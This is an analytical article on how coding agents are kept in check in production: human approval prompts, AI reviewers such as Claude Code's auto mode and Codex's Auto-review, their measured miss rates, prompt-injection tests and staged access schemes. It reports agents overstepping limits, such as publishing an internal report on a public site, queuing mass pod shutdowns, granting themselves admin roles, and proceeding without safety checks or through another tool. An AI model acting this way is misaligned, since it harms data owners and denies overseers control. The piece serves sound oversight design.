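Even an attentive user may not know what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of *python3 setup.py*, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

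Many users get tired of prompts and turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Some Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) mentions one settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without a sandbox or approvals. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the GPT-5.6 file deletions were most common when both the sandbox and the automatic reviewer were off (quoted in Willison, 2026).

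### One swapped command

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers stopped the command 13.6 per cent of the time. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

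| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so asking people like them to check its approvals would have stopped very few more commands. They also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as they worked, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The share that auto mode stopped did not change with the length of the session.

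Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Developers would probably pay more attention to a prompt that involved their own customer database. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The drop in vigilance is easier to believe, because it comes from comparing testers with each other and fits earlier research on security warnings. That research, summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), found that repeated exposure can make people pay less attention.

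### How auto mode decides

Suppose the bookshop's agent is adding delivery notes in auto mode. It edits the order form without review because the file is in the project folder. It then runs the tests, which the developer has already allowed with a permission rule. Auto mode applies these rules before any review, but it ignores very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python command.

The agent then tries to run its migration on a server called *shop-prod*. No rule covers this, so the request goes to the reviewer, which was Claude Sonnet 5 by default in November 2026 (Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*). In the design Anthropic described in March, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision without reasoning, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding.

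The developer asked for delivery notes but said nothing about changing production, so the reviewer should block the migration. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue, such as using the development database. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something, for example by claiming that it owns a database it wants to delete. It removes the output because a web page or file could contain instructions meant to mislead the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and output made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions.

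However, the reviewer may not know what a command will affect. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a similar problem with `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. The command can be safe in one project and destructive in another, depending on what "clean" does. In the paper's tests, reviewers that relied on text blocked both dangerous commands and harmless versions of them. Using a command's observed effects reduced both harm and needless blocks.

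A reviewer limited to commands would also have struggled with the script that deleted 48,000 files in September. It could have read the script, but it wouldn't have seen the links into the real project.

Anthropic has filled one such gap. Claude Code now checks for uncommitted work itself before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the reviewer.

### Hard and soft denials

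Some blocks are absolute, while others depend on what the user asked for. Anthropic distinguishes these rules:

| Rule | Example | What can lift the block |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule in the permission settings | A command the company never allows | Nothing, because Claude Code applies it before the reviewer sees the request |
| Hard denial | Sending private code or secrets to an outside service | Nothing in auto mode, so the user has to leave it or run the command personally |
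| Soft denial | A force push or a production deployment | An exception in the settings, or a request for that exact action |

Whether a soft denial applies depends on the user's wording. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. The user can also add limits. If she writes "don't deploy until I've looked at it", the reviewer should block a deployment that it would otherwise have allowed. However, the reviewer looks for that message in the conversation each time, so the limit may be lost if Claude Code drops the message when shortening a long conversation. A deny rule in the settings isn't lost this way.

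A company that relies on soft denials should also know that its developers can override them by adding exceptions to their own settings.

By default, the reviewer trusts only the working folder and the servers already set up for the repository. An administrator can describe other trusted systems in ordinary sentences, much as they would for a new engineer.

Administrators can name production systems in the same way. Until they do, the reviewer treats any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive. This would catch *shop-prod* but might miss a live database on a server called *db-7*. A rule based on names might not have helped at PocketOS either, where the agent referred to the volume by an identifier. Auto mode's current rules also cover deleting stored data that Claude didn't create in the session and the user didn't name, which fits that case much better.

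### Codex reviews only the boundary

Codex's reviewer, called Auto-review, judges only requests that would otherwise pause for a person's approval, mainly requests to do something outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. As of May 2026, these requests went to the user unless someone turned Auto-review on.

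Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Without Auto-review, it would have stopped to ask 720 times.

Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, Auto-review receives command output and the agent's visible messages, and it can run read-only checks. The extra information helps it identify what a command would affect, but also includes more text that could mislead it. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning.

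Auto-review also rates the risk of each action. Under the policy OpenAI described in May, low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead unless a rule forbids them. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical ones. If a review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so it won't stop an agent from deleting the wrong files in its own project folder. Loosening the sandbox's restrictions also reduces what Auto-review checks. For example, if a developer gives the sandbox unrestricted network access, a command that changes a live database may no longer need approval and would then run without being checked.

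Auto-review refused 90.3 per cent of the artificial examples of overeager actions that OpenAI tested it on. In further testing, people and AI systems found ways to mislead it into approving commands. OpenAI was working on fixes, but doesn't expect this kind of reviewer to offer guarantees.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic first evaluated auto mode in March on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and the 52 real overeager actions mentioned earlier. Auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of the overeager ones. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

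The second check explains much of this result. The quick filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary ones, or 850 in 10,000. The second check reduced needless blocks to about 40 in 10,000, but it also let more overeager actions through.

When auto mode's reviewer missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) does not authorise a force push. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

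An independent test found much higher miss rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. The requests often left the permitted scope unclear. A user might ask the agent to delete old test files for certain tickets without telling it to leave colleagues' files alone.

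| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original requests | Permitted actions blocked, original requests | Out-of-scope actions approved once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

With the original requests, there was no clear evidence that the reviewers could tell permitted actions from out-of-scope ones. This counts less against the reviewers because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any command output, so the reviewers had no way to know it. A person who remembers whose files they meant has that information, which gives human approval an advantage if the person is paying attention.

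The last column comes from a retest of the same actions with the limits added to the request. Reviewers made far fewer mistakes, but Codex still approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it assessed the likely damage as low.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with clear limits, none of the three agents attempted an out-of-scope action. This is encouraging, but with so few runs the true rate could still be nearly 1 in 100. The limits also came from the test's own answer key, whereas real users will forget some. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help, and Claude Code's reviewer was inconsistent, approving 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

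These results don't contradict the 89 per cent from the study with paid testers. That study used clearly dangerous commands, while many of Yang and colleagues' examples were wrong only because the files or jobs belonged to someone else.

### Real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

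This supports auto mode, but the figures aren't accident rates for ordinary use, and they depend on which sessions Anthropic's systems flag. If a session is flagged for an alarming action that auto mode blocked, it counts as harmless and lowers auto mode's percentage. People who chose different modes may also have given their agents different work.

Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and auto mode's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review.

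The second test is a weak measure of auto mode because the attacks rarely succeeded against the Claude models even without a reviewer (0.09 per cent of the time on average). Auto-review made a larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, against which the attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time without it.

Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
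- In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have interrupted training work on hundreds of GPUs.
- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

Any of these could have been expensive. They also show how much access the agents had.

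### One miss every 59 days

Suppose a company's agents complete 200 tasks a day and attempt something dangerous once in every 2,000 tasks. That makes one dangerous attempt every 10 days. If the reviewer misses 17 per cent of them, one gets through about every 59 days, or roughly six a year. The table shows how this changes with the miss rates from the different tests:

| Check | Share missed | One gets through about every |
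|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 days |
| Paid testers | 86.4% | 12 days |
| Auto mode, with unclear limits (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 18 days |
| Auto mode, real overeager actions (Anthropic) | 17% | 59 days |
| Auto mode, clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% | 91 days |

The volumes are invented and the tests used different kinds of actions, so the table can't be used to predict any company's accidents. But it shows that even a good reviewer will sometimes miss a dangerous action.

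Almost everything the reviewer blocks will also be harmless. If each task involves 50 actions, a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent means about 40 needless blocks a day, compared with one correct block about every 12 days. Claude Code lets users look through blocked actions and approve them for a retry. Someone who does this daily will see hundreds of false alarms for each real danger, and may start approving blocked actions out of habit.

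A reviewer can make accidents much rarer, but it doesn't reduce their blast radius. When it wrongly approves a command, the command runs with all the access the agent already has. If that access includes permission to delete the customer database, one wrongly approved command can still delete it.

Anthropic therefore still recommends "reviewing Claude's actions yourself" for "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure." Clicking "approve" is a weak check, since the paid testers stopped only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session. The developer has to check what the command will change, for example by reading the Terraform plan before she applies it. She can do that for one production change a week, but not for every action in 200 tasks a day.

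## When should an agent be allowed to act in production?

Companies differ in how they limit what agents can do to live systems. Some let agents only propose changes, which people or a deployment pipeline then apply. Others let agents carry out a few operations that are easy to undo. Anthropic has gone further by giving agents broad access to some internal systems while trying to cap the damage they could do.

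### Three answers

The argument for letting agents only propose changes is that this keeps most of the benefit and prevents most direct accidents. An agent that can read the logs and write a fix has already done much of the work, and if it has misunderstood the problem, a reviewer can catch the mistake before it affects production. Jarmak's agent for her own website submits each change as a proposed edit and can't write to the production database or publish a page. In December 2025, AWS similarly advised customers using its DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in their cloud systems, to grant it read-only permissions and avoid any that allow changes or deletions.

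Supporters of narrow access reply that some repairs are so routine and reversible that waiting for a person adds delay but little judgement. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google applies this to site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running. Google's agent, AI Operator, is the first to respond to an alert. It needs a person's approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents. If the alert doesn't clear, it investigates again, and it hands over to an engineer when it can't find the cause. Google gives agents more autonomy only after they do well on past incidents for which experts have confirmed the correct repair. The agent has to name the exact program and version, so a suggestion to "roll back" without them counts as wrong.

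The argument for broad access is that agents can now do work that once took a person or a team, so restricting them means losing a lot of useful work. Agents at Anthropic routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, and Anthropic says this makes its developers more productive. Anthropic concludes that the balance "tips heavily toward adoption", provided the products can be made safe.

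Anthropic gives no figures for the gain in productivity. The risk is also fairly small for an internal service, since an outage mainly affects colleagues. Anthropic's statement is much weaker support for letting an agent change the only copy of customers' orders. Anthropic says that an agent with read-only database access can be deployed "far more broadly than one that writes to prod".

### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

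OpenAI (2026) published its internal rules for Codex on 8 May. Administrators require a sandbox, and staff can't override that requirement or choose full access. Codex can contact approved addresses but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

The sample rules let Codex run some harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval. Some of these commands read the status and logs of programs on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, so Codex can help an engineer diagnose a fault. None of the rules lets Codex change those programs, so a restart would normally need approval. That approval may come from a model, since OpenAI says Auto-review now handles most of the company's use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

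OpenAI also logs users' requests, approval decisions and command results. When security software flags something Codex did, another agent analyzes those logs for the security team. The analysis helps the team distinguish a mistake from an attack, but only after Codex has acted.

It's hard to tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI lets its agents do more in production. Anthropic describes how much harm its agents could do, while OpenAI describes the limits on Codex but doesn't say whether Codex could take down a live service.

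### What cloud products allow by default

AWS and Microsoft both sell agents that can diagnose and repair live systems. Both agents start with read-only access.

| | AWS DevOps Agent, August 2026 | Azure SRE Agent, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How a customer permits changes | Registers a role for the agent and switches on a separate setting | Gives the agent a role that includes write access |
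| Who approves a change | A person, every time | A person in Review mode, nobody in Autonomous mode |
| Deletion | Refused, even if a person approves it | Delete and remove commands blocked |

AWS added write actions to its agent on 25 August 2026, eight months after advising customers to avoid write permissions. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested these actions on two deliberately broken systems. In the first, the agent found a missing network route, asked for approval and restored it. In the second, it planned to restore a missing firewall rule but couldn't, because the operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions.

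AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) permits almost everything except managing accounts, identities and credentials, but AWS treats the policy as an upper limit. According to the documentation Takayama quotes, each approval produces temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources.

Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents in Azure, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks run in Autonomous mode unless the user changes the setting. If a team grants write access and keeps this default, the agent may restart a live service without asking for approval. Microsoft also lists creating a role assignment among the commands the agent can run. An agent whose role permits this could give itself more access, so teams should leave that permission out.

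In August, *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) described a stricter boundary for the same product, in which a human approves every change. Customers should check each plan's mode, whichever description matches their version.

### What too little access costs

An agent that can't see production may misdiagnose a problem. If the bookshop's orders start failing, an agent that sees only the code may blame the latest change to the order form when the real cause is a full disk. According to Malesevic and Heiser's shorter article, also called *AI in SRE*, one of Google's principles is that AI systems need continuous access to production data to make correct decisions. This is a strong argument for read access, but not for letting the agent carry out the repair as well.

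Incidents also need fast repair. Suppose the bookshop's site fails at night and an engineer takes 20 minutes to wake up, log in and approve a restart. At its average rate of 400 orders a day, the shop would lose five or six orders in that time. A payment company could lose far more.

Google has measured some time savings, mostly from helping people investigate incidents. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers a likely cause and next steps reduced the average time to bring an incident under control by 10 per cent. Dashboards that gather the relevant evidence reduced it by about 44 per cent for the incidents they support. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't report how much time it saved by acting alone. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) describes a method that keeps a person in the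 loop, and demonstrates it on a simulated incident. The best evidence for faster repair therefore supports letting agents read production data. A further benefit from letting them change it is plausible but hasn't been shown.

Requiring approval for everything has its own cost. Mehta objects that the person is then still "operating the system one click at a time".

A small team may have only one engineer and no staging copy. If it bans its agent from production, the agent has nowhere realistic to test a change. But the team may also have untested backups and nobody free to notice a mistake, which makes write access riskier. A temporary copy of production would solve most of the testing problem without letting the agent change the live system.

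### Faster mistakes and absent supervisors

Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's mistake in production can spread further and faster than a human operator's. Google therefore requires the tools that agents use to support a dry run, which reports what an action would do without doing it. Agents can change production only by sending requests to a separate control system, which limits how often they can act and checks, for example, that enough capacity remains before it diverts traffic away from a group of servers. If the risk looks unusually high, the control system sends the action to a person for approval. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses every agent. It could stop a series of bad restarts, but a deletion that takes nine seconds would probably finish before anyone pressed it.

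Microsoft found that an agent can act even when safety evidence is missing. The agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines, but the logging service failed after the third. Instead of stopping, it relied on a similar earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission for the shutdown, and the approval policy didn't cover the route it used.

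Microsoft is building a guard outside the agent that assesses each operation, its target and the evidence for it, but calls this the least settled part of its design. Teams can already enforce simpler checks in ordinary software. For example, a script can withhold a shutdown command until it has five successful results, regardless of what the agent remembers.

People remain responsible for what an agent does, even if they were asleep when it acted. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article promoting Claude Code's auto mode, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he switches out of that mode when he works on production infrastructure. He checks each action by hand because "you're still responsible for what happens".

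Jarmak argues that companies should assign responsibility only where a person has control, meaning that the person can see the evidence in time and stop the action. She cites a comparison of 41 government policies on human oversight, which concluded that people generally can't perform the functions those policies give them. Her own approval queue had a hidden flaw that let some scripts go ahead when a required component was missing. A team can check for such flaws by rejecting a harmless request and confirming that nothing runs.

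If an agent acts alone, no reviewer can fairly be blamed for a particular action. Whoever granted the agent access is responsible instead, so that person needs to know what that access permits.

### Could any tool have caused the outage?

Amazon argues that any tool or person could have caused the Kiro outage, which means access control was at fault. A narrower role would have prevented the outage whether a person or an agent gave the command.

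The argument doesn't show how often agents cause such failures. Amazon says there is no evidence that errors are more common with AI tools, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. But this doesn't establish that agents are as safe as people, because Amazon's statement doesn't compare changes made by agents with changes made by people who have similar permissions and tasks.

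If people made one destructive error in every 10,000 production changes and agents made two, a company would need about 235,000 changes from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Amazon may be one of the few companies with that many. However, if its agents work under engineers' own identities, it may not be able to tell from its logs which changes the agents made.

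Even at the same error rate as people, agents could cause more accidents because, as Mehta notes, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident. A broad role may also have seemed safe for years because careful engineers never used most of its permissions, whereas an agent may try any permitted route that appears to solve the problem. Amazon is therefore right to fix the role, but companies shouldn't assume that access that has worked for people is as safe for agents.

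### What the outage surveys count

Surveys from 2026 seem to suggest that AI often causes outages. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders by Undo, a debugging company. Of these, 81 per cent said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Qodo's survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders, *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*, reports that one organisation in four had suffered a complete outage caused by AI-written code.

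These percentages count organisations with at least one incident, so they can be high even if AI-written code is no worse than human code. Suppose a company has ten incidents, and each has a one in five chance of involving AI-written code simply because AI wrote a fifth of the code. The chance that at least one involves AI-written code is 89 per cent.

New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring a change, with 78 per cent of respondents reporting more incidents when AI-written code ships. Its heading, "78% more incidents", is wrong because 78 per cent is the share of respondents who reported an increase, not the size of the increase. All three companies sell products that help find or prevent software faults, so they benefit if customers are worried.

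A more basic problem is that the surveys mostly concern faulty code that a team released in the normal way. Nolan describes an example from the code-review company CodeRabbit in which an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but would have taken down the production database if released. The assistant didn't need access to production to create that risk, so a ban on agents in production wouldn't have prevented it. Better tests and gradual releases can catch such faults. Cyera's collection of cases is more relevant to the question of access because it covers damage done by agents themselves.

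The surveys show a weakness in the proposals-only approach. In New Relic's survey, 62 per cent of technology leaders said their teams ship AI-written code without checking it line by line. If nobody reads or tests a proposal properly, applying it through a pipeline mostly delays the mistake.

### Five operations on one service

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's access separately for each kind of action, because hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that the agent can safely replace credentials. The scheme below applies her approach to the bookshop's order service.

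| Operation | Agent's access | Reviewer | Means of undoing it | Evidence needed before widening access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Read-only access to this service, with secrets and personal details masked | Nobody in advance; the security team checks samples | None, if private data leaks | Test writes fail, and planted fake secrets never reach the agent |
| Restart a process | One named process, at most once every ten minutes | The engineer on call, at first | Start it again, though unfinished requests may be lost | Approved restarts that needed no correction and left the service healthy |
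| Roll back a release | Can ask the pipeline to reinstall one of the last three releases | The engineer on call | Reinstall the newer release | Successful rehearsals, with a correct list of the fixes each rollback would remove |
| Change a schema (the database's structure) | Can write a migration, which the pipeline applies | The database administrator | A tested reverse migration, or a backup if data is lost | Successful rehearsals in both directions on realistic data |
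| Delete data | None; the agent can draft a request and count the affected records | The owner of the data, who runs the deletion | Soft delete, or a backup the agent can't reach | None is sufficient, so a person always decides |

**Reading logs** is the safest place to start, but it isn't harmless. Microsoft's agent once uploaded a test screenshot to a free public website to read the text in it. Another time, it found a customer's secret, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The bookshop should limit where the agent can send data as well as what it can read.

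Restarts are the best action to let an agent take on its own because a failed restart usually does little harm. After a restart, the shop should check that customers can place orders, since the command can succeed while the service stays broken.

Microsoft suggests watching an agent's recommendations for two to four weeks before letting it act alone on familiar problems. A team with two such incidents a week would see only eight cases in four weeks. If the agent handled all eight correctly, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate would be about 31 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 successes without a failure, or nearly three years at that pace. Jarmak notes that a track record applies only to the model and setup that produced it, and the team would probably change models several times before then.

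A small shop therefore can't rely on its record alone. It might still allow restarts early, because the ten-minute limit prevents a rapid loop and an engineer can take over. Anthropic uses the same reasoning for broad access, though here the worst result of a restart is fairly small.

**Rolling back a release** can remove good changes along with the bad one. If the bookshop has released 12 more changes since the faulty one, including a security fix, going back to the older version removes that fix too. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend switching off the faulty feature or releasing a targeted repair instead. The bookshop could let its agent switch off selected features before considering automatic rollbacks. The pipeline should also block rollbacks past a schema change unless someone has tested the older code with the new schema.

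**Schema changes** can become harder to undo over time. The shop can safely remove a new, empty column for delivery notes, but once customers have used it, removing it deletes their notes. If rehearsals go well, the team could let the pipeline add optional columns without the administrator's approval. Changes that remove or convert data should still need that approval.

Only a person should delete production data. AWS and Microsoft have both built this rule into their products, but blocking delete commands isn't enough, because an agent can also destroy data by overwriting it or dropping a column. Microsoft also recently closed a gap that let its agent perform a blocked action through a different tool. The database itself should therefore deny the agent's account permission to delete data, overwrite it or drop columns.

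A good record can't justify removing this limit. To be reasonably confident that an agent makes fewer than one wrong deletion in 10,000, the bookshop would have to see about 30,000 correct deletions in a row, far more than a small shop is likely to need.
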